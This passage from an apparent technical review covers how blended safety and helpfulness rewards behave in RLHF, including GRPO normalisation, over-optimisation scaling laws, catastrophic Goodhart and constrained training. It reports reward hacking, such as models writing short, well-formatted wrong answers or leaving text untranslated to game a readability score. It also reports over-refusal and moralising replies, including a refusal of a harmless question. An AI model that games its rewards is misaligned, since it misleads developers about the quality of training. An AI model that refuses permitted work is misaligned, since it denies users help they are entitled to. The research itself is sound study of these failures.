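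A weight only sets the exchange rate between fish and wood, and at a constant exchange rate the best plan is to specialise, even though this front has no dent and the scores have no errors. The user who asked for 60% wood probably wanted 60% of the output to be wood. MOC, He and colleagues' own method, is closer to that meaning because it adds a penalty when the rescaled scores are far from the requested weights. Its single model produced outcomes on the front and near the requested proportions. The comparison shows the difference between two readings of a percentage more than it shows a weakness in the optimiser that followed the blended reward.

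The takeover was less apparent in the same paper's language experiments. He and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama-2-7B on the blended reward at five settings. For both harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness, the results fell in exactly the order the weights implied. These runs had a KL penalty, which prevents complete specialisation, and the variety of prompts probably helped too. If the best answer to one question changes at a safety weight of 30% and the best answer to another at 70%, the average moves gradually even though each answer switches abruptly. A smooth curve of averages is therefore weak evidence that the answer to any particular question will change gradually.

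Evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the front, according to a 1997 result by Das and Dennis that Lee and colleagues cite. In the original three-answer example, the careful answer has the highest weighted sum at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and one of the two extreme answers has the highest at all other weights.

Changing the weights sometimes has almost no effect because the two scores barely conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models rank a pair of answers the same way. Harmlessness and helpfulness scorers agreed on about 26% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from unrelated scores. Scorers for the quality and the faithfulness of summaries agreed on about 44%. With one such pair of summary scorers, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every mixture, and even separate models for each mixture differed only slightly. When two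 scores are almost unrelated, some answers can do well on both and have the highest weighted sum at most weights, so a user who changes the weights and sees no difference may not be giving up anything on either score.

### The scale of the scores

Changing the scale of one score can also change which answer wins. Tripling every helpfulness score leaves the order of the answers on both qualities unchanged, but the careful answer, originally at (0.6, 0.6), then wins only for $w_s$ between 0.667 and 0.818. At 50/50, its blended reward is 1.2 and the full answer's is 1.5, so a user who requests an even balance gets the full instructions for picking the lock.

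Tripling the helpfulness scores has the same effect on the ranking as tripling the weight on helpfulness, so a requested 50/50 mix of safety and helpfulness becomes a 25/75 mix. Tripling the scores also weakens the KL penalty, because the gaps between the answers' combined scores grow while β stays the same. At β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model would give the full answer 95% of the time.

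Scores from Bradley-Terry training have a natural unit, but it measures agreement among annotators, not importance. If annotators agree more readily about which reply is more helpful than about which is safer, the gaps between helpfulness scores are larger, and helpfulness counts for more in an equally weighted sum even though nobody chose to favor it.

Rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1, as Wang and colleagues did, removes the most obvious differences in scale. But it relies on the highest and lowest scores, which may be rare. If safety lies between 0.95 and 1 for most answers and falls to 0 for a few, its range is already 0 to 1, so rescaling doesn't change it, and helpfulness will still determine nearly every comparison.

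Lee and colleagues found a related limit when they reproduced MO-ODPO, a method that updates the model towards the better of two sampled answers. They note that with unscaled rewards, the choice between the two answers depends mainly on whichever reward varies more. They applied the recommended rescaling, but the outcomes still clustered together whatever mixture they requested. Their explanation is that the weights can change which answer wins only if the two answers differ on both qualities, and their starting model seldom produced such pairs. They attribute the result to their own set-up, which used a smaller model and lighter fine-tuning than the original study.

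### Variance within a group of answers

In training, the spread of scores among answers to a single prompt often matters most. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt. In its usual form with several rewards, it adds up each answer's scores, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

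Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed what this does to the individual scores. In a large group, the correlation between the safety score and the advantage $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_s, A) = \frac{\sigma_s^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(r_s, r_h)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the safety score within the group, $\sigma$ is that of the total, and the scores already include any weights. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to $\sigma_s/\sigma$. With standard deviations of 1 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, safety has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage and helpfulness 0.98. Training then mostly follows helpfulness, even though the developer gave the two scores equal weight.

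The problem is worse when the scores conflict. If the same two scores have a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives −0.33 for safety, so the update tends to make safer answers less probable. If their spreads were equal, this would happen at that correlation only if safety had a weight below one third. Because their spreads are unequal, it happens at a nominal 50/50 weighting, and the user gets no sign that the effective weights have changed.

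This imbalance arises when the algorithm adds the scores before putting them on a common scale. The effect is the same as tripling the helpfulness scores, except that the relative scale can differ from prompt to prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cause the imbalance, since Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlation for Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division.

The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation for each score separately before adding the results, whereas ordinary GRPO adds the scores first. Suppose a group contains each of the three answers once, with the careful answer at (0.6, 0.6) and the helpfulness scores tripled. Ordinary GRPO gives the full answer an advantage of 1.03, the careful answer 0.32 and the refusal −1.35. With or without the tripling, MO-GRPO gives the careful answer 0.32 and the full answer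 and the refusal −0.16 each. If the two scores are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the MO-GRPO advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues first compared the algorithms on a simulated choice among 50 actions, with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The experiment shows that a noisy reward can outweigh more precise ones. It provides little evidence about trade-offs, because the average of every reward rises with the same underlying value, so the same action is best for all three.

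The translation experiments are closer to the problem of mixtures. The researchers trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare the results with translations from the model before training. For Llama-3.2-3B the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original model |
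|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability by lowering accuracy, and in some cases the model stopped using Japanese altogether. One sentence that it left in simple English scored 0.99 for readability. The other two starting models, Sarashina and Qwen, also traded accuracy for readability, although the judge still preferred the GRPO-trained version of each to the original.

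A flawed readability score contributed to this failure by counting text in the wrong language as readable. A further experiment, on translation into Chinese, helps to separate the effect of this flaw from the effect of blending the scores. With the original readability score, 68.7% of the outputs from the GRPO-trained Llama model were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. The judge preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's only 33.2% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 71.7% of the time. With a heavy penalty for text in the wrong language, these preference rates rose to 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Correcting the score removed most of the difference between the two methods, which suggests that most of the damage came from what the readability score rewarded, although its high variance had directed the training towards it.

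For general instruction-following, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a score for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where the model began, and Llama showed the same pattern. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the original model the right outcome when two important scores conflict. That standard is debatable, because giving two opposed scores equal influence can cancel the training signal, and a user who cared more about one of them would want the model to change. MO-GRPO as tested gives every score the same weight, and the researchers leave unequal weights, such as those for safety and style, to future work.

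### GDPO and what normalisation discards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately within the group, but does so because GRPO can assign the same advantages to different totals. Suppose two answers are each scored on two tests, with one point per test. GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case one answer passes both tests. GDPO's separate normalisation doubles the advantages in the second case. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. GDPO also applies the developer's weights after normalising each reward, so it can represent unequal mixtures.

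Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A program can check both, so these scores come close to meeting the assumption of perfect measurement. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 originally answered 29.8% correctly and exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time. After training with GRPO, the figures were 23.1% and 10.8%. With GDPO, they were 29.4% and 6.5%. Since GDPO did better on both measures, GRPO's loss of accuracy was not necessary to shorten the answers. The loss came from the way GRPO combined two good scores into one training signal. Accurate scoring alone would not have prevented it, so it was not a Goodhart loss.

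Normalising did not make the weights a reliable control, though. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the weight on correctness held at 1. As they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. It clearly increased only at 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals. A model can learn to write less within about a hundred training steps, but learning to solve harder problems takes much longer, so training satisfies the length reward first at almost any weight. When they gave credit for length only if the answer was also correct, changes in the weight had a steadier effect.

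Separate normalisation also has a drawback, seen in work on self-driving cars. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with a reward that covered collisions, comfort, speed and progress. Nearly 80% of the groups of trajectories sampled from their pre-trained planner contained no safety violation. Rewards in those groups differed mainly in comfort and other secondary factors, but dividing by the group's standard deviation made these small differences as large as the difference between a collision and a safe drive. The rare dangerous cases then had too little influence on training. Plan-R1 still subtracts the group average, but it divides by a constant so that groups whose rewards vary more produce larger updates.

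The same difficulty could arise with MO-GRPO and GDPO in a language model. Replies to a request for a pancake recipe may differ in safety score by 0.01, and replies to the question about the locked door by 1. Normalising safety within each group makes the two differences the same size. GDPO later normalises across the batch, but this cannot restore the original proportions because it divides every advantage by the same number.

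A fixed scale for each score, measured once over many prompts, avoids both problems. It puts safety and helpfulness in comparable units and still distinguishes trivial differences from serious ones. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on translation, using averages and standard deviations from an earlier dataset. The model did not sacrifice accuracy for readability, and the result was only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They caution that these statistics vary between kinds of text, so if the scale is measured on one set of prompts, the same weights may balance the scores differently on another.

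## How errors in the reward models add to the loss

Real reward models measure neither safety nor helpfulness exactly, and their errors can change how much of one quality the blend gives up for the other. The effect depends less on the size of an error than on what it is correlated with. To see why, let each score equal the true quality plus an error:

$$r_s = S + e_s, \qquad r_h = H + e_h$$

Here $S$ and $H$ are an answer's true safety and true helpfulness, and the blended reward is $B = w_s r_s + w_h r_h$. Suppose a developer selects answers with a high blended reward, for instance by sampling many and keeping the best. If all these quantities are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, the expected safety of an answer with blended reward $b$ is

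$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid B=b] = \mathbb{E}[S] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}\,\big(b - \mathbb{E}[B]\big)$$

The change in true safety is therefore proportional to its covariance with the blend, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. If the covariance is negative, selecting harder for the blend makes answers less safe. Written out, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,B) = w_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Cov}(S,e_s)\big] + w_h\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,H) + \mathrm{Cov}(S,e_h)\big]$$

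### When selection lowers true safety

Suppose $S$ and $H$ each have variance 1, their correlation is −0.5, and the errors are independent of both. The covariance is then $w_s - 0.5\,w_h$, or $1.5\,w_s - 0.5$, which is negative whenever $w_s$ is below 1/3. A user who asks for 30% safety gets answers that are less safe than the average answer before selection. Exact scores would also make the answers less safe, so the drop comes from the trade-off between safety and helpfulness rather than from the errors. Independent errors enter only through $\mathrm{Var}(B)$, so they weaken the effect of selection but can't reverse its direction.

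Now suppose the helpfulness score also rewards unsafe detail that doesn't help the user, so that its error has a covariance of −0.2 with true safety. The covariance of safety with the blend becomes $w_s - 0.7\,w_h$, and safety falls whenever $w_s$ is below 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. At $w_s = 0.38$, exact scores would have made the answers safer (covariance +0.07), but the flawed score makes them less safe (covariance −0.054), which is a Goodhart loss.

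For example, suppose both errors have a variance of 0.25, there are no other correlations, and the selected answers have a blended reward two standard deviations above average. With exact scores, true safety rises by 0.26 and true helpfulness by 1.59. With the flawed helpfulness score, true safety falls by 0.19 and true helpfulness rises by only 1.49. Yet the measured safety score rises by 0.14, because selection also favours answers whose safety the scorer overestimates. A developer who looked only at the training scores would conclude that safety had improved.

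The same flaw matters much less to a user who puts most of the weight on safety. At 80/20, it lowers the covariance only from 0.70 to 0.66. A helpfulness score that rewards unsafe detail most affects users who ask mainly for helpfulness, so a developer who tests only safety-heavy mixtures could miss the problem.

### Over-optimisation curves

Under joint normality, true safety changes linearly as the selected blend rises. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton give a similar formula for a single score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the score is true quality plus independent normal noise, the expected gain in quality is the gain in the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. In their experiments, true quality fell while the score rose, which this formula rules out.

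Measuring that fall with human judges would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

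In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β how quickly it turns into a decline, so the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, so it was more than a curve drawn through known points.

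Larger proxy models allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, and all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a lower β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to six billion parameters made little difference to where the gold score peaked.

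Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores to noise, which reduces α. They attribute most of the eventual decline in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, in which the model gives answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Collecting fresh comparisons during training would help with extremal Goodhart. Under their assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score and leaves the loss from noise unchanged.

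The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so it acted like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings. The curves measure departure from a gold reward model, so they leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

### Direct alignment and ensembles

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO don't use a separate reward model, but the trained model's own probabilities still imply a reward. That implied reward comes from the same finite set of judgements, so it can have the same errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the study of over-optimisation to these methods. It notes that the KL term alone had not been enough to prevent reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning.

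Another response is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this in the same setting of gold and proxy models. Later variants aim to use fewer computing resources than running many separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of one network and differ only in their final layers, ensembles built from LoRA adapters, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. According to its survey, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

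Suppose five helpfulness scorers each have an error with a shared part and an independent part. Averaging their scores divides the variance of the independent part by five. But if each scorer's error has a covariance of −0.2 with true safety, the average error does too, so by the covariance formula safety still falls at weights below 0.41. Adding more scorers of the same kind would reduce the noise without changing that threshold. This fits the evidence that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites on ensembles and parameter averaging, where the members share systematic errors, so combining them mitigates reward hacking without eliminating it.

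A developer can also lower the reward of answers on which the reward models disagree. This helps with unfamiliar text, where separately trained models tend to diverge, but not with a mistake they all make. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proposes the more cautious objective of finding the language model that does best against an adversarially chosen reward model. This can help with a shared error only if the set of reward models considered includes one without it, and five reward models trained on the same annotators' rankings may all share it.

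### Rare but very large errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a model near the answers on which its reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed because its extremes become rare very quickly.

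Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$. About one answer in a trillion then has an error above a million, and those errors average two million. A model that gave such an answer once in every 100,000 replies would raise its average score by about twenty points. Raising the probability of an outcome from $q$ to $p$ adds roughly $p\log(p/q)$ to the KL divergence, which is about 0.00016 here. The model's other replies would be normal, so the true quality of its answers would hardly change. The model could raise its score by any amount, with an even smaller KL divergence, by giving answers with larger errors more rarely.

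When the error is normally distributed, this strategy requires more KL divergence for the same gain as the answers become more extreme. To raise the average error by $c$ using answers whose error is $t$ standard deviations above the mean, the model must give them a fraction $c/t$ of the time, which requires a KL divergence of roughly $ct/2$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true quality are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

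That guarantee covers the overall quality the reward is meant to measure, not each part of a blend. It also requires independence, which the researchers say seems not to hold in practice. In the earlier example at $w_s = 0.38$, every error is normal and therefore light-tailed, but stronger selection still steadily lowers true safety because one of the errors is correlated with it.

Blending offers little protection against heavy tails. If the helpfulness error is heavy-tailed and the safety error is independent of it, the blended error is heavy-tailed at every positive helpfulness weight. Lowering that weight from 50% to 5% shrinks the extreme scores tenfold, but in theory the model can compensate by giving even rarer answers. A bounded score removes the danger, as Kwa and colleagues point out, because no single answer can then raise the average by much.

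They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores from Starling, a seven-billion-parameter model, were approximately normal over 16,000 texts generated by Llama-7B-chat. A smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens were also approximately normal, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The highest-scoring string they found in a direct search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, although the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

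The theorem also shows only that harmful low-KL models exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence grow during training, in which case quality may improve. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists the question of when optimising a proxy remains safe among the field's main open problems.

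### Turning points that depend on the other score

Each score in a blend can have its own value beyond which further increases do harm. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this value the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they describe as the first study, to their knowledge, of over-optimisation in composite rewards. Their results show that it is wrong to find each proxy point separately and stop each score there.

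A small example explains why. Suppose a safety score rises as an answer adds warnings and a helpfulness score rises as it adds detail, and that readers dislike long answers. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two scores and let true quality be

$$q = a + b - \tfrac12 a^2 - \tfrac12 b^2 - \tfrac12 ab$$

Quality peaks at $a = 1$ when $b$ is zero, but at $a = 0.5$ when $b$ is 1, because the added detail has already used up some of the reader's patience. Quality is highest, at 0.67, when both scores are 2/3. Raising both to 1, the best value for each when the other is zero, gives a quality of 0.5, which is no better than raising only one of them.

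Moskovitz and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's words matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The evaluation score averaged three measures of word overlap and three of variety. They first trained models on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and each time the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two proxy points, where the score had peaked in the single-reward runs.

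Their remedy replaces fixed weights with targets. The model stays as close as possible to its starting version while each average score $v_i$ has to reach its proxy point $\theta_i$. The training problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $v_0$ is the negative KL divergence and each $\mu_i$ is a weight that training adjusts. When a score is below its target, its weight increases, so training pays more attention to it. Once the score passes the target, the weight falls. One version of the method, µ-PPO, treats the target as a minimum and keeps the weights non-negative. Another, ξ-PPO, requires the score to equal the target and lets a weight become negative, which actively pushes an excessive score back down.

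Both versions scored higher in evaluation than ordinary training on a fixed blend, even though the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO scored slightly higher than µ-PPO, possibly because µ-PPO's intent score drifted past its target. A third version maximised the blend while capping each score, but it did less well, probably because its training was unstable. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better than the fixed blend, whose weights the researchers had tuned for the shorter run.

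Raising the targets by 10% pushed the scores beyond the useful range and lowered the evaluation score. Lowering them by 10% sped up early progress but led to a lower plateau. Targets taken from the joint surface worked better than targets found one reward at a time. This is the most direct evidence that a score's useful range depends on the rest of the blend.

The experiment favoured the method in one respect. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose the evaluation measures so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, not to model human preferences. The study therefore shows how to handle turning points when they exist, but not how common they are, and neither reward concerned safety. The method also needs regular access to the true objective. Another version searches for the targets within a single run, which takes less compute, but it still has to query the evaluation score. *Mitigating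 Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the approach to a single learned reward model and used a gold model to find the proxy point.

Targets are also difficult to use with a preference-conditioned model. A user who moves from 50/50 to 80/20 wants a different balance, but the weights are learned to reach fixed targets and don't represent anyone's preferences. The developer would need a pair of targets for each mixture, chosen with some measure of what users of that mixture value.

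### Blends that favour the easier score

A blended reward can also degrade a quality that it scores correctly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the blended reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 as the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, and the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

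The blend's optimum was sound, since a correct answer in the right format and length would have earned all three points, but training settled on something worse. As in the GDPO experiments, the model learned the easier goals first, here format and length. Yuan and colleagues explain that once wrong answers that satisfy both dominate the samples, few correct answers remain for training to reinforce. Over three test sets, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 55.9% to 37.5% with fixed equal weights, but rose to 60.7% with weights that shifted during training towards whichever score was lagging. Fixed equal weights did not always reduce accuracy, since the weaker DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with them.

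Li and colleagues analyse a case in which maximising the total reward favours the easier score. One kind of response always earns a reward for brevity but is correct only 10% of the time. The other is correct 91% of the time but brief only 10% of the time. If brevity and correctness are worth one point each, the first kind earns 1.10 points on average and the second 1.01. They prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO, training moves the model entirely to the first kind, even if it starts by strongly favouring the second. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning one of them.

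Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer wanted. If correctness and brevity matter equally to them, the brief response is better and the loss of accuracy is a trade-off. By the researchers' condition, training goes wrong in this example only if correctness matters at least about 1.11 times as much as brevity. In that case each score is accurate, but the weights are wrong, so the blend is a poor proxy for the developer's preferences.

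In their experiments, Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts when correctness and brevity were rewarded equally, compared with 58.1% when the brevity reward applied only to correct answers. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Normalising the rewards separately, which Ichihara and colleagues had proposed to stop one reward from dominating, didn't prevent the collapse either.

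These experiments paired correctness with brevity, speed or format. Safety and helpfulness could behave similarly, because a refusal almost always earns a high safety score, while a helpful answer has to get the substance right. But the size of the effect may differ, because a program can check correctness in the mathematics experiments, whereas a helpfulness reward model gives partial credit and makes errors.

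Adding a second reward can also reduce over-optimisation. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that a reward model that scores several attributes is harder to exploit, because a poor answer has to look good on all of them. It adds that these models often score answers less accurately than single-score ones, since detailed labels are harder to collect. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training only for the presence of the requested objects produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. A second reward, based on human preferences, delayed these shortcuts and made them milder, but they could still dominate after long enough training.

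A second score probably helps when exploiting a flaw in the first score lowers the second. For example, leaving out an image's background lowers its score for appeal. A brevity score doesn't protect a correctness score in this way, because a wrong answer can be as short as a right one. Safety and helpfulness scores can limit each other's errors on plain refusals, which score low on helpfulness, and on openly harmful instructions, which score low on safety. They protect less against answers that both scores overrate.

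### Qualities that neither score covers

Even accurate scores for safety and helpfulness leave out other things that users care about, such as honesty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to such omitted qualities. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so not every combination is possible, and each has a minimum value. A machine optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

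Their first theorem is that if the machine settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower one of these attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

In a simple example, a user values the sum of a model's safety, helpfulness and honesty, and the squares of the three can add up to at most 3. The model starts at 0.8 for safety, 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, a total of 2.6. Training on an equal blend of safety and helpfulness can at first raise both to 1 without reducing honesty, which brings the total to its maximum of 3. Further gains require giving up honesty. If honesty can't go below zero, training ends with safety and helpfulness at 1.22 each and honesty at 0. The total is then 2.45, so the user is worse off than at the start, although both measured qualities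 have risen by about half.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person, which is typical when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. This is true of any algorithm that raises the proxy to its highest possible value.

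The theorems describe the danger of optimising without limit. Language-model training stops well short of that, and the theorems don't estimate the loss after an ordinary training run. The qualities of an answer also don't always compete. For example, correcting a factual error can make a reply more honest, more helpful and safer.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper on multitask incentives studies a similar problem in the design of pay. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a bonus for the measured task draws work away from the rest. Teachers paid by their pupils' test results, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the worker would do a reasonable amount of everything on a fixed wage, the best bonus can be zero. The model also implies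 that when tasks compete for effort, poor measurement of one is a reason to weaken the incentives on the others. By analogy, a developer with an unreliable safety score may do better to optimise the whole blend of safety and helpfulness less than to shift weight between them.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on the economics of incomplete contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, so economists study how to design good incomplete ones, for instance by planning to renegotiate. The paper recommends that AI researchers likewise expect a permanent gap between the reward and what people want, and design for it.

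Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two such remedies. The first requires the machine to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. In the second, the person regularly revises the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently matter most relative to their cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these revisions guarantee improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly between revisions, and if the person can see how every attribute is changing, including those the current proxy omits.

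## What the loss looks like in a model's answers

The effect of optimising a flawed safety score first appeared in conversation models as a stock reply. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, for example, the models recommended therapy or professional help. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

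They based this diagnosis on scores from the reward model used in training. While training a 52-billion-parameter model, they periodically scored its answers to held-out prompts. Answers to hostile prompts eventually scored in the upper tail of the original comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Answers to ordinary requests stayed within the usual range of scores and could probably have scored higher. The researchers expected such a model to be very difficult to provoke but not very helpful. They did not report how often the therapy reply appeared.

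Safety was probably the easier score to satisfy, as brevity was in the mathematics experiments, because a reply like "I can't answer that" does well on almost any hostile prompt. The labelling made this worse because red-teaming workers chose the more harmful reply at each turn. Models could learn from the data what to avoid but not, beyond the first turn, how to reply well to a hostile user. Bai and colleagues wanted models to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Their partial remedy was to train on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changes the balance between the two scores but can't teach models a kind of answer that the safety data lacks.

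Some of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness came from the limits of small reward models. Multiplying the weight on the harmlessness data by ten during reward model training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

### Evasive and moralising replies

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train a harmless assistant that was never evasive. An AI model replaced humans in judging harmlessness, comparing pairs of answers using a short list of written principles. Humans still judged helpfulness. The resulting models were almost never evasive, but too much training led to what the paper describes as Goodharting. Some replies to harmful prompts were overly harsh, and others added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior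 to other races, one model answered no and explained why racism is harmful. It then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen.

The paper supports this finding with sample answers, which show that the habit exists but not how common it was. The researchers also judged their remedies by reading samples. They rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory replies, drew on 16 principles when labelling, and made the labels less confident. When the AI judge reasoned step by step, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 100%. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced less extreme replies. This may be because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between two answers' scores and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4, so the limit greatly reduces what a model gains by making a mild reply harsher.

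The same paper shows how much the apparent loss depends on the instructions given to raters. The labelling in the earlier project had probably favoured evasive replies. For the new evaluation, the researchers told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under this instruction, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the older human judgements fell late in training, and the researchers suspected the model was becoming more evasive. Yet a separate scorer, applied to the same model's answers to 64 hand-picked prompts, rated them steadily less harmful as training went on. The older reward model may have predicted its annotators' choices well, but those choices didn't reflect everything the developers wanted from a safe reply. The new raters also came from a different company, so the instruction may not explain every difference from the earlier results.

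### Refusals of harmless questions

MAESTRO's refusal to name animals that people hunt for fun is a simple case of over-refusal. Lee and colleagues had put all the weight on harmlessness and none on helpfulness, so a refusal would rank above a helpful answer if its safety score was even slightly higher. It is hard to see what danger the refusal removed. If it removed none, it should not have scored higher on safety, and the user lost a useful answer without becoming any safer.

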